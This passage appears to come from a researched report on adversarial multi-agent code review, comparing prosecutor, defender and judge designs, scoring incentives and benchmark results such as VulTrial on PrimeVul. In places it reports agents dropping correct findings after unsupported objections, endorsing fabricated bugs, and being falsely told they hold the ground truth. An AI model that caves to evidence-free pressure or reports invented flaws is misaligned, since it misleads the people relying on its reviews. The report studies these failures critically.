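Some experimental evidence supports being strict with the defender. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested how language models that audit code for vulnerabilities respond to misleading evidence from static analysis, which examines code without running it. False assurances that code was safe significantly reduced detection of vulnerable code, by 13 to 19 percentage points, in four of seven newly tested models. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations, and often shifted the models' answers away from the claim. A defender's unsupported claim that "the caller checks this"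 may mislead a judge in the same way as a false assurance, although the experiment used the output of software tools, not another agent's arguments.

### The points that some instructions announce

Several published prompts describe the review as a competition with points. The scheme comes from systematicls, and *Adversarial Review* spells it out for all three roles:

| Role | If correct | If wrong |
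|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | +1, +5 or +10 for a real finding of low, medium or critical severity | No stated penalty |
| Defender | The finding's score for a correct disproof | "-2x[severity score]" for dismissing a real flaw |
| Judge | +1 per correct verdict | −1 per incorrect verdict |

The prosecutor loses no points for a false finding, so reporting a 10-point issue with a 5% chance of being real still raises its expected score by half a point. These designs deliberately reward such reports because the prosecutor's task is to produce every possible issue and leave the filtering to the defender and judge.

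The defender has to weigh a gain against a loss. Let p be the probability that a finding is false, s the points for a correct disproof, and k the number of times larger the penalty is. Conceding earns nothing. The expected score from disputing the finding is:

E = p × s − (1 − p) × k × s

Disputing is worthwhile when E is greater than zero. Dividing by s gives p > k(1 − p), which rearranges to:

p > k / (1 + k)

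For k = 2 the threshold is 2/3, which SkillsMP's *Skeptic* prints as "confidence > 67%". In the pagination example, the defender should dispute the crash on an empty list because that finding is almost certainly false. For the finding about negative pages, suppose the defender assigns a 60% chance that every caller rejects them, and the finding is worth 5 points. Disputing it would earn 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point on average, so the defender should not dispute it.

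Because the score s cancels out, the threshold is the same for trivial and critical findings. A team that wants the defender to be more certain before disputing critical findings has to raise the penalty multiplier k for them. A penalty of four times the score gives a threshold of 80%, and nine times gives 90%.

SkillsMP's *Skeptic* tries to add caution by telling the defender to reconsider any disproof with an expected value below 2 points. With the usual scores, the defender must be about 73% sure its disproof is right to reach that threshold for a 10-point finding, and 80% sure for a 5-point finding. A disproof of a 1-point finding can never reach it, since even a certain one earns only 1 point. The rule therefore requires the most certainty where a mistake matters least, although the file separately requires the defender to read every cross-referenced file before disputing a critical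 finding.

The judge's points have a different weakness, which is that they can encourage guessing. If a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "unresolved" earns nothing, the judge can always pick the more likely side without expecting to lose points. The scoring rule therefore has to reward "unresolved" or penalise errors more heavily. If "unresolved" earns 0.4 points, the judge should rule only when it is more than 70% sure.

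*Adversarial Review* also tells the judge that it has access to the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. This is false, as a note to the user in the file acknowledges. The note claims that the pretence makes the judge more careful, but the file offers no evidence for this. A judge that believed the statement might instead check the code less.

### Do models follow the announced rule?

Nobody actually awards or deducts the points. SkillsMP's *Adversarial Bug Hunt* says that the scores are a prompting technique and "are not tracked". The double penalty can produce the "calibrated caution" that danpeg claims only if the model acts on the announced numbers and has a reasonable estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule for factual questions and also warns that an incentive does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance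 of being right.

The closest measurements come from question answering, where a model can answer or abstain. Answering is like disputing a finding because it risks a penalty, and abstaining is like conceding. The threshold for answering has the same form as the threshold for disputing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, from a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. When a wrong answer lost one point, stating the rule improved every model's average score, and Grok 4's improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better to abstain every time, because they still answered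 too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how multiple-choice questions would be scored, with points ranging from +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to +8 and −1. If refusing scores zero, a model should answer only above 89% confidence in the first case and always guess in the second. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but did not choose the answers and refusals that would earn the most points. They did better when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This somewhat supports writing out the calculation for the defender, as SkillsMP does.

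Other experiments found almost no response to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with announced penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models still answered nearly everything, even when the penalty made frequent abstention the best policy. Also instructing them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

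Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should have raised it.

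Poor self-knowledge was only part of the reason. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by only about three percentage points.

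The reward for abstaining may matter more than the penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that offered +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles of honesty. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. When the researchers varied the parts of the prompt, the abstention reward had the strongest effect. Under the rules in the published files, the defender earns nothing for a correct concession. Adding a reward might influence the defender more than a larger penalty would, but it would also change how confident the defender should be before disputing a finding. If k = 2 and a correct concession earns the finding's full score, the defender should dispute only when its confidence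 is above 75%.

None of these experiments involved a defender answering findings about code. They suggest that announcing a penalty can make a model more cautious, but the exact multiplier is unlikely to set a dependable threshold. Telling the defender that it may concede could have a larger effect than the multiplier, and could also make it concede too much.

Taking the threshold out of the prompt is more dependable. The defender states its confidence, and the orchestrator forwards a dispute only if that confidence exceeds the threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied a threshold this way to models' stated confidence, every model's average score on very difficult questions improved. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where always abstaining scores zero. All ten models still scored below zero because they were overconfident to begin with. Moon corrected confidence estimates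 using questions with known answers, but found that a correction learned from one set of questions could fail on another. A correction based on one codebase might likewise fail on the next.

### Fewer roles or more prosecutors

*Tribunal* has no separate defender. One prosecutor attacks each changed file, and the judge then looks in the code, documentation and comments for a justification. This uses one fewer agent, but the judge has to build the defence before ruling on it. For the pagination function, the judge would need to notice that an empty slice is harmless. hekman316 gives no measurements, and asks readers whether one-sided roles work better than telling a single model to be harsh.

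*Tribunal* also has a prosecutor that looks only for problems between files, such as callers that still use a function's old inputs. An agent that reads only the pagination file cannot tell whether negative page numbers ever reach it. The cross-file prosecutor could trace the callers and give the judge a definite answer.

Other designs divide the work by type of flaw. Agents Playbook assigns each prosecutor one class of bug. In latere-ai's *debate*, each prosecutor chooses a topic, such as security or performance, and the orchestrator tells later prosecutors which topics are taken. Specialists may find flaws that a general reviewer would miss, but they produce more findings for the defender to answer and may report the same flaw twice. The orchestrator should merge duplicates before the defence begins and keep any evidence that differs between them.

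latere-ai's program departs furthest from the basic procedure. The defender is a copy of the session that wrote the code, so it knows why the author made each choice, but it also carries the author's commitment to them. It exchanges several rounds of argument with each prosecutor, and the program applies a repair whenever it concedes. There is no judge, and a person receives only the disputes that remain. In the sample output, the defender concedes an off-by-one error in pagination and the program fixes it, while a dispute over a database query goes to the user. The two sides can therefore settle a finding without any independent check, and a mistaken concession changes the code before anyone else has looked at it.

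## Does splitting the roles give better verdicts?

The main test of separate roles on code is VulTrial, which Widyasari and colleagues describe in *Let the Trial Begin*. With GPT-4o, it told apart about twice as many pairs of vulnerable and safe functions as a single agent did. Both approaches were close to chance on individual functions, and in 2026 a single agent with a better prompt got more pairs right than VulTrial using the same model. Outside code, experiments with courtroom roles have found little or no gain in accuracy over simpler prompting.

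### How VulTrial works

VulTrial runs four agents on one function at a time, all on the same model:

1. The security researcher (the prosecutor) lists possible vulnerabilities, with a reason and a likely impact for each.
2. The code author (the defender) answers each finding with a refutation or a "mitigation", which concedes the flaw and proposes a fix.
3. The moderator writes a neutral summary of both sides.
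4. The review board (the judge) reads the function, the arguments and the summary. It rules each finding valid, partially valid or invalid, and adds a severity and a recommended action.

Widyasari and colleagues compare the moderator to a judge and the review board to a jury, but only the review board makes a decision. The agent called the code author did not write the code and is only prompted to respond as the author would, in a confident tone, before a panel of experts.

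In one example, a function fails to check for negative positions in a list, which lets an attacker read data outside the list. The prosecutor reported this flaw and a supposed problem with data types. The defender conceded the first finding and refuted the second by showing that the code handles unsupported types safely. The judge upheld the first finding as a high-severity flaw. It agreed that the type handling was safe, but still called the second finding "partially valid" because a later change to the code might introduce a problem.

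VulTrial then labels a function vulnerable only if the judge rules at least one finding valid, of high severity and in need of immediate repair. The test scores only this label, not the individual verdicts, so a vulnerable function counts as correctly labelled even if the judge upheld the wrong finding.

### How the test scores pairs

The test uses 435 pairs from PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable functions from real C and C++ projects. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. The system labels the two functions separately, and there are four possible outcomes:

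- Correct: it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one.
- Both flagged: it calls both functions vulnerable.
- Both cleared: it calls both functions safe.
- Reversed: it clears the vulnerable function and flags the repaired one.

A system that flags everything finds every vulnerable function but gets no pair right. This makes the measure stricter than F1, which rewards frequent flagging.

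The share of correct pairs can still mislead. Suppose a reviewer ignores the code and flags each function with probability p. The expected shares are:

- Correct = reversed = p(1 − p)
- Both flagged = p²
- Both cleared = (1 − p)²

At p = 0.5, this reviewer gets 25% of pairs right, more than any version of VulTrial. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) therefore also reports a net score, the correct pairs minus the reversed ones, which is zero for a guesser at any p. Real models can fall below 25% correct because they tend to give both functions the same label. Of the 68 models tested in the paper, 64 did so more often than independent guessing would predict.

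### Results with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5

The table gives the GPT-4o results as percentages of the 435 pairs. GPTLens is the earlier auditor and critic system, which Widyasari and colleagues adapted from its original use on smart contracts.

| Method | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9.20 | 9.89 | 74.26 | 6.67 | 2.53 |
| GPTLens | 10.11 | 55.40 | 28.05 | 6.44 | 3.67 |
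| VulTrial | 18.62 | 41.15 | 28.74 | 11.49 | 7.13 |
| VulTrial, tuned moderator | 22.07 | 35.40 | 30.80 | 11.72 | 10.35 |

Widyasari and colleagues report in the abstract of the conference version that their untuned system got 41 more pairs correct than the single agent and 37 more than GPTLens (81 pairs, compared with 40 and 44).

Much of VulTrial's gain came from giving the two functions in a pair different labels more often. It did this in 131 pairs, and the single agent did it in 69. When the labels differed, VulTrial labelled both functions correctly 62% of the time and the single agent 58%. The extra pairs that VulTrial separated may have been harder, so its judgment may have been better than these percentages suggest. But across all 870 functions, its accuracy was only 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for the single agent.

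With GPT-3.5, VulTrial raised the share of correct pairs from 6.21% to 15.63%, but reversed pairs rose almost as much, from 5.5% to 14.25%. Widyasari and colleagues note that VulTrial on GPT-3.5 got more pairs right than a single GPT-4o agent and cost slightly less, at $7.46 for the whole test against $8.10. But its net score, correct pairs minus reversed pairs, was lower, at 1.38 against 2.53. These results are therefore a poor reason to replace a stronger model with several copies of a weaker one.

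With GPT-4o, VulTrial cost about $32, four times as much as the single agent. The single agent answered once per function. The experiment didn't match the budgets, for example by letting the single agent answer four times and take a vote. The single agent also had a different prompt and no severity threshold. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that the roles caused the whole gain.

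### Tuning one agent at a time

Widyasari and colleagues also tuned the agents by training the model further on examples of each role. To make these examples, they chose 50 short pairs that were not in the test, told GPT-4o the right label and the known vulnerability, and collected its correct outputs. They removed the labels before training. Tuning cost about $17 per agent.

Only the tuned moderator improved the result, from 81 correct pairs to 96. Its summaries were about 16% shorter than before, and Widyasari and colleagues suggest that this helped the judge identify the main points. This version was the best of seven tuned ones, all compared on the same test pairs, so part of its lead may be luck.

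Tuning the prosecutor lowered the share of correct pairs to 12.41%. The training examples averaged 1.25 findings per function, and the tuned prosecutor reported 2.58 instead of 4.11. The shorter lists left more vulnerable functions without an upheld finding.

Tuning the defender lowered the share to 11.95%. The original defender conceded about two findings for every one it refuted, while the tuned one refuted four for every one it conceded. The system then cleared both functions in 72.18% of pairs, up from 28.74%. A defender that disputes more findings can therefore make the verdicts worse.

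### What each role adds

To see which agents mattered, Widyasari and colleagues removed them from the version with the tuned moderator.

| Agents removed | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.07 | 35.40 | 30.80 | 11.72 |
| Code author | 14.48 | 63.68 | 11.95 | 9.89 |
| Code author and moderator | 14.48 | 61.84 | 14.48 | 9.20 |
| Moderator and review board | 2.07 | 93.56 | 1.15 | 3.22 |
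| Moderator | 7.36 | 8.51 | 77.70 | 6.44 |

The first removal is the paper's best evidence for a dedicated defender. Without the defender, the system flagged 76% of all functions instead of 52%, and the net score fell from 10.35 to 4.59. The judge still had the code and could have looked for rebuttals itself, but it seems to have accepted many findings that a defender would have disputed. The experiment doesn't show whether the quality of the rebuttals mattered. Any opposing text might make a judge less willing to uphold a finding, and a control with generic refutations would help separate the two effects.

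The fall to 2.07% when the code author decides is less informative. In that version, a function counts as vulnerable if the defender concedes even one finding, whatever its severity. Suppose the defender concedes each finding with probability 2/3, in line with its usual ratio, and the prosecutor reports four. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one concession is:

1 − (1/3)⁴ = 98.8%

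The system flagged about 96% of functions. The decision rule alone could have caused almost all of the collapse, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a neutral judge. A fairer test would apply the same severity threshold to the defender's decisions.

The last row also has a problem. Its four figures are identical to those the paper gives for a different experiment, in which all four agents were present and the researchers had tuned the prosecutor, defender and moderator. Two experiments are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on every outcome, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

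The figures in the repeated row fit the tuning experiment better. When Widyasari and colleagues tuned only the prosecutor and defender, the system cleared both functions in 76.09% of pairs, close to the 77.70% in that row. In the versions without a defender, removing the moderator raised this share only from 11.95% to 14.48%. The row is worth checking in the published version and the experiment's released files before relying on the claim that the moderator is essential.

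### More rounds of argument

VulTrial can repeat the exchange between the prosecutor, defender and moderator before the judge rules. When Widyasari and colleagues tried this with the tuned moderator, each extra round lowered the score.

| Rounds | Correct | Both flagged | Findings per function | Concessions per refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.07 | 35.40 | 4.22 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 20.00 | 39.77 | 3.55 | 2.5 |
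| 3 | 18.62 | 44.60 | 3.43 | 3 |

They attribute the decline to changes on both sides. The prosecutor withdrew findings that the defender had disputed, and the defender conceded a growing share of the rest. The judge then flagged more functions, including safe ones. In the three-round version, the judge overruled the defender's refutation in 100 of 868 functions, so it was not simply following the defender.

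Part of the rise in concessions may have come from the prosecutor withdrawing mainly disputed findings. That would leave a list with a larger share of findings the defender had already accepted, even if the defender accepted no new ones. The fall in correct pairs is the firmer result, and it favours a single exchange for this system.

### One agent with a better prompt

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are long superseded, so VulTrial's scores are mainly of historical interest. A later experiment on GPT-4o is still useful because it compares the four roles with a better single agent. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which Widyasari co-wrote, improves the harness, meaning the prompt and code that surround the model. The starting harness has one agent reason through the function's sequences, branches and loops before giving a verdict.

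An optimizing agent then repeatedly rewrites this harness. After each rewrite, a separate detection agent labels 202 pairs, and the optimizer receives feedback on which labels were wrong. The researchers ran this search with a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and applied the resulting harnesses to GPT-4o. The table compares the harnesses' results on the 435 PrimeVul pairs with the earlier results.

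| Method, all on GPT-4o | Correct pairs | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, original prompt | 40 | 2.5 |
| One agent, structured prompt | 74 | 4.1 |
| VulTrial | 81 | 7.1 |
| VulTrial, tuned moderator | 96 | 10.3 |
| One agent, optimised prompt | 103 | 9.7 |

The structured prompt alone accounts for most of the difference in correct pairs between the original single agent and VulTrial, but VulTrial still leads more clearly on the net score. A single agent with the optimised prompt scores higher than the untuned VulTrial on both measures and roughly the same as the tuned version, both of which use four agents.

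The optimised result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Ceka and colleagues report the most accurate of several harnesses they tried on GPT-4o. After they removed five pairs that overlapped with the optimizer's data, the harnesses got between 79 and 101 of 430 pairs right. Even the weakest was close to VulTrial's 81 of 435. The search also required labelled examples and many model calls, although the finished harness is cheap to run. Nobody in this comparison optimised VulTrial's prompts this way, so its four agents might regain the lead with better prompts.

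### Newer models and other code tests

Ceka and colleagues took VulTrial's figures from the original paper and did not rerun it on newer models. They found that better harnesses still help single agents. A harness optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share of correct PrimeVul pairs by 8.4 percentage points on that model and by 14.7 points on Opus 5. Comparing one agent with several on a newer model therefore requires a strong single-agent prompt.

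Newer models do not necessarily get more pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs with one short prompt, and the models got between 7% and 18% of the pairs right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9% and GPT-5.2 scored 8%, both lower than VulTrial's score with GPT-4o.

But the newer models make different errors. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 labelled both functions correctly in 17.7% and reversed the labels in only 1.9%. When it gave the two functions different labels, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for VulTrial on its own test. Its main error was flagging both functions as vulnerable, which it did in 53.3% of pairs. A good defender might reduce this error by showing that the repair removed the alleged flaw, but no one has yet tested the roles on such a model.

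Some PrimeVul cases may be impossible to settle from the code the agents receive. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2025 study by Risse and colleagues, who found that many functions in such datasets are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

VulTrial also did poorly on SVEN, another set of vulnerable and repaired code. *VulAgent* (2025) reports that it got 4.82% of pairs right there and flagged 95.2% of the safe functions. The paper's own multi-agent system, which forms hypotheses about vulnerabilities and then tries to validate them, got 26.5% of pairs right on SVEN and 26.6% on PrimeVul, where VulTrial got 18.6%. Several agents may therefore be useful without a prosecutor and defender, if they divide the work of checking a claim instead of arguing over it.

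*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports a larger gain from debate. In its system, ReasonVul, agents with different reasoning styles debate each other. ReasonVul achieved a relative improvement of 81.24% over VulTrial's 22.07%, which implies that it got about 40% of pairs correct. The agents differ in how they reason as well as in what they argue, so the result does not isolate the effect of opposed roles.

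### Predicting rearrest

Outside code, the two sides often argue for fixed answers instead of disputing a list of flaws. In *AgenticSimLaw*, Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) used agents as prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge to predict whether a young adult offender would be rearrested within three years. They took 1,412 cases from a US survey, each with 27 facts such as education, employment and criminal history. They intended the system for research and said courts should not use it for sentencing or parole.

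The prosecutor argues that the person will be rearrested and the defence argues the opposite. Unlike VulTrial's defender, neither side can concede. Each side plans in private, then gives an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing argument. The judge privately records a prediction and a confidence level after each exchange, and announces its verdict in the seventh turn.

Chun and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials with each of 16 small models. As a baseline, they asked the same models for an immediate prediction on 150 cases. They also tried prompts that asked for reasoning first, but the immediate prediction gave the highest accuracy. The table lists the six models for which the paper gives results for both the trials and the baseline.

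| Model | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, trial | F1, one prompt | F1, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 3 | 77% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 74% | 76% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Marco-o1 | 73% | 75% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 71% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 70% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 68% | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.5%. With 100 cases per model, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Only 28% of the people in the data were rearrested, so predicting "no rearrest" every time would be right in about 72% of cases. A random forest, a standard statistical method for tables of data, reached 76.1% without a language model.

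Each trial used about 9,100 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, compared with 650 to 800 for a single prompt that asks for reasoning. A single agent could answer each case 11 to 14 times with the same number of tokens. Chun and colleagues did not test a vote among that many answers, but the trial was not clearly more accurate than even one of them.

Chun and colleagues justify splitting the roles mainly by consistency and transparency. With split roles, F1 varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.08. This is useful to someone who has to choose a model without testing it, but less so to someone who can test several and pick the best. The trial also leaves a full transcript, though they caution that its explanations, while plausible, may not be the real reasons for the prediction.

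### Plaintiff, defendant and judge on legal questions

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, tested a similar structure on a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They used 1,250 yes-or-no questions from five datasets, four on law and one on general logic. Their "3-Ply" design uses four model calls per question: the plaintiff argues for "yes", the defendant argues for "no", the plaintiff replies and the judge decides.

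They compared it with a single call and with an ordinary nine-call debate, in which three agents answer, revise their answers twice after reading each other's, and then vote. Neither design improved significantly on the single call, so there is no significant gain that extra computation might explain. Average F1 differed by at most 1.5 points across all the methods.

Each multi-agent method disagreed with the single call on roughly 7.5% to 10% of questions. When the method with a plaintiff, defendant and judge disagreed, it was right 47.0% of the time, so it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

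One question shows how the opposing arguments can help. A privacy policy said that an app collected "geolocation data", and the model had to decide whether this covered location data from WiFi. In a single call, the model answered "no" because the policy did not mention WiFi. The plaintiff argued that the policy's definition included any information about the device's position, whatever its source. The defendant objected that the wording was ambiguous, but the judge correctly accepted the broader reading.

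Splitting the roles also changed the mix of errors. Wrong "no" answers made up 82.0% of the single call's errors but 65.6% of those from the plaintiff, defendant and judge. Steging and colleagues suggest that the more polarised arrangement may be responsible. The speaking order could also contribute, since the plaintiff always argues for "yes", speaks twice and has the last word before the verdict. Swapping the sides' positions on half of the questions would test this.

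A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the effect of discussion from that of extra computation. On the privacy questions, three agents that voted without discussion reached an F1 of 89.43 with three calls. Two rounds of discussion raised this to 90.31 but required nine calls. The difference is less than one point on 250 questions, and the experiment did not include a vote among nine independent answers.

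### Expert panels on Japanese civil law

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from discussion, but its three agents have different expert personas rather than the roles of prosecutor, defender and judge. They discuss whether a statement follows from articles of Japan's Civil Code. In one version they negotiate until enough of them agree. In the other they discuss for a fixed number of rounds and then vote by ranking the possible answers.

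The self-consistency baseline takes three separate answers from one model and chooses the majority. This is a better comparison than a single answer because, like splitting the roles, it uses extra computation. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions.

| Model | Three answers and a vote | Panel, consensus | Panel, ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.97% | 87.23% | 89.37% |
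| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.73% | 88.46% | 84.78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.98% | 88.56% | 85.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.10% | 64.53% | 68.53% |

The panels helped two models, did not help the strongest and harmed the weakest. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to recognise another agent's mistake to benefit, but that a very capable model may have little left to gain. Both explanations fit the table, though four models are too few to establish at what level of ability either one applies.

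The gains for the two middle models might not hold if the baseline used as much computation. Three agents speaking in each of three rounds produce nine messages before they vote, while the baseline has only three answers. Nguyen and colleagues also generated text at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers very similar, so a majority vote can correct few errors. A fairer baseline would take nine or more answers at a higher temperature.

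The transcripts show some real corrections. Under one article, nobody could cancel a certain kind of legal act except in one situation, which the question described. A single agent missed the exception in all three runs. In the panel, the first agent identified it and the others agreed.

When Nguyen and colleagues varied the panel on Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion, much as VulTrial's score fell. In one case, the panel judged a statement that a person who holds land as security must pay its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three agents correctly accepted it in the first round. In the second, one agent objected that the article did not contain the words about the contract, the other two agreed, and the panel wrongly rejected the statement.

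## What if the two sides agree too easily?

In the civil law panel, two agents abandoned a correct answer after a third raised a mistaken objection. This is false consensus, agreement that the evidence does not support. It can also happen in code review, where the prosecutor may drop a real flaw after a confident reply, or the defender may concede a false alarm without reading the code. Qiu and Gill (2026) encountered this problem in their study, *Adversarial Review*, and tried to fix it by changing the prompts. The study has the same title as the skills.sh instruction file but tests a different procedure.

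### What agreement is worth

Agreement between two agents is strong evidence only if each reached its opinion independently. Suppose half of all findings are real, and a prosecutor and a defender each judge a finding correctly 80% of the time. Each independent opinion that the finding is real multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If both independently think it is real, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the defender only repeats the prosecutor's opinion, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to larger groups, where one early, confident and wrong message can produce many votes that look independent.

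Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers to match others. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, then reconsidered the questions they disagreed on. About 37% of answers changed even when an agent saw nothing from the others. Of the answers that stayed the same under that condition, 29% changed to another agent's answer when the agent could see the others' choices. Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

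*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes agents' readiness to agree largely to training on human ratings, which rewards helpfulness and discourages confrontation. If so, telling an agent to be critical works against its training, so a review needs rules that make agreement harder to reach.

### A reviewer, a critic and no judge

Qiu and Gill's procedure has three agents:

1. The main agent writes the code, or a plan for it. The work then stays frozen during the review.
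2. A reviewer reads the work and writes a review.
3. A critic reads the same material and the review. It decides whether each reported flaw is real and names any that the reviewer missed.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers with a revised review. They continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
5. The main agent edits the work to address the agreed review, and the new version goes through the whole process again.

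The work passes when the reviewer finds no flaws and the critic agrees at once. Quick agreement therefore counts as a sign of quality, although an outside observer cannot distinguish it from false consensus.

The reviewer starts as a prosecutor. The critic acts as a defender when it disputes a finding, but as a second prosecutor when it adds one. If the reviewer approves the code and the critic objects, the two have swapped sides, so "reviewer" and "critic" fit them better than "prosecutor" and "defender". Because no separate judge rules on their dispute, the study can test whether the dispute helps, but not whether a neutral judge would decide it well.

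### Results on programming problems

Qiu and Gill first used 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competitive programming tasks. All the agents in this and the study's other experiments ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The strongest competing method was MARS (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is modelled on academic peer review. An author agent writes an answer, several reviewers assess it without seeing each other's comments, and a meta-reviewer accepts it or sends it back with suggestions. The reviewers act as prosecutors who may also approve the answer, the meta-reviewer acts as a judge, and there is no defender. In the original tests, on question answering and mathematics with older models, MARS was roughly as accurate as open debate and used about half as many tokens. On difficult science questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% with MARS and 47.5%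 with debate, using 7,903 and 17,083 tokens per question respectively.

| Method | Agents | Solved, all 105 | Solved, 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One agent that reviews itself | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding a critic who could answer the reviewer helped, while adding a second independent reviewer did not. The setup with a reviewer and a critic solved 91 problems, compared with 86 for MARS and 81 for a single agent.

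The new procedure's five-problem lead over MARS is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even if the new procedure solved every problem that MARS solved, plus five more, when two equally good methods differ on five problems, one of them wins all five in 1 of 16 comparisons on average. The ten-problem lead over a single agent is less likely to be due to chance.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for MARS, 82% and 39 hard problems in its results table and 85% and 43 in the text. The table is probably right, because the text also puts MARS five points above the simpler methods and three hard problems above the single reviewer, which matches the table. If the text's figures were right, the lead over MARS would shrink to about two problems and the methods would tie on the hard ones.

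The number of revisions differed too. The methods with one or two reviewers allowed a single edit, and MARS stopped after two rounds. The new procedure keeps revising until a version passes on the first attempt. Some of its gain may come from those extra revisions. Testing the procedure with the same number of edits but no critic would show how much.

### Two false agreements

The second test measured the reviews themselves. It used 100 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark built from human reviewers' comments. GPT-5.2 compared the agents' comments with the human ones.

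| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, repaired prompts | 0.533 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Reviewer and critic, original prompts | 0.457 |

The method that had come first on LiveCodeBench came last when it used its original prompts. Adding the critic made the reviews worse than a single reviewer's, and Qiu and Gill traced the problem through two cases.

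On one pull request, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic was supposed to filter this list, but it endorsed every item and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 marked three of the five as fabricated. F1 for this pull request was 0.250.

In the other case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then agreed, and the final review omitted the bug. F1 was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for MARS, which reported the bug. VulTrial's extra rounds caused a similar loss because its prosecutor withdrew findings that the defender had disputed.

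A judge might have saved the second finding by noticing that the reply contained no evidence, but the benchmark only weakly supports this idea. MARS, which has a judge, scored about the same overall as two reviewers without one.

### Three replies with fixed duties

In the original prompts, the critic could only agree or disagree. Qiu and Gill replaced those two options with three replies, each of which requires a particular response from the reviewer.

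| Critic's reply | When the critic uses it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every finding is real and none is missing | Keep all the findings unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts a finding | Revise the finding or drop it |
| Disagree, with a concern | The critic doubts a finding but has no code against it | Cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

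The reviewer must also include any missed bug that the critic names. Nothing else about the system changed, and F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533.

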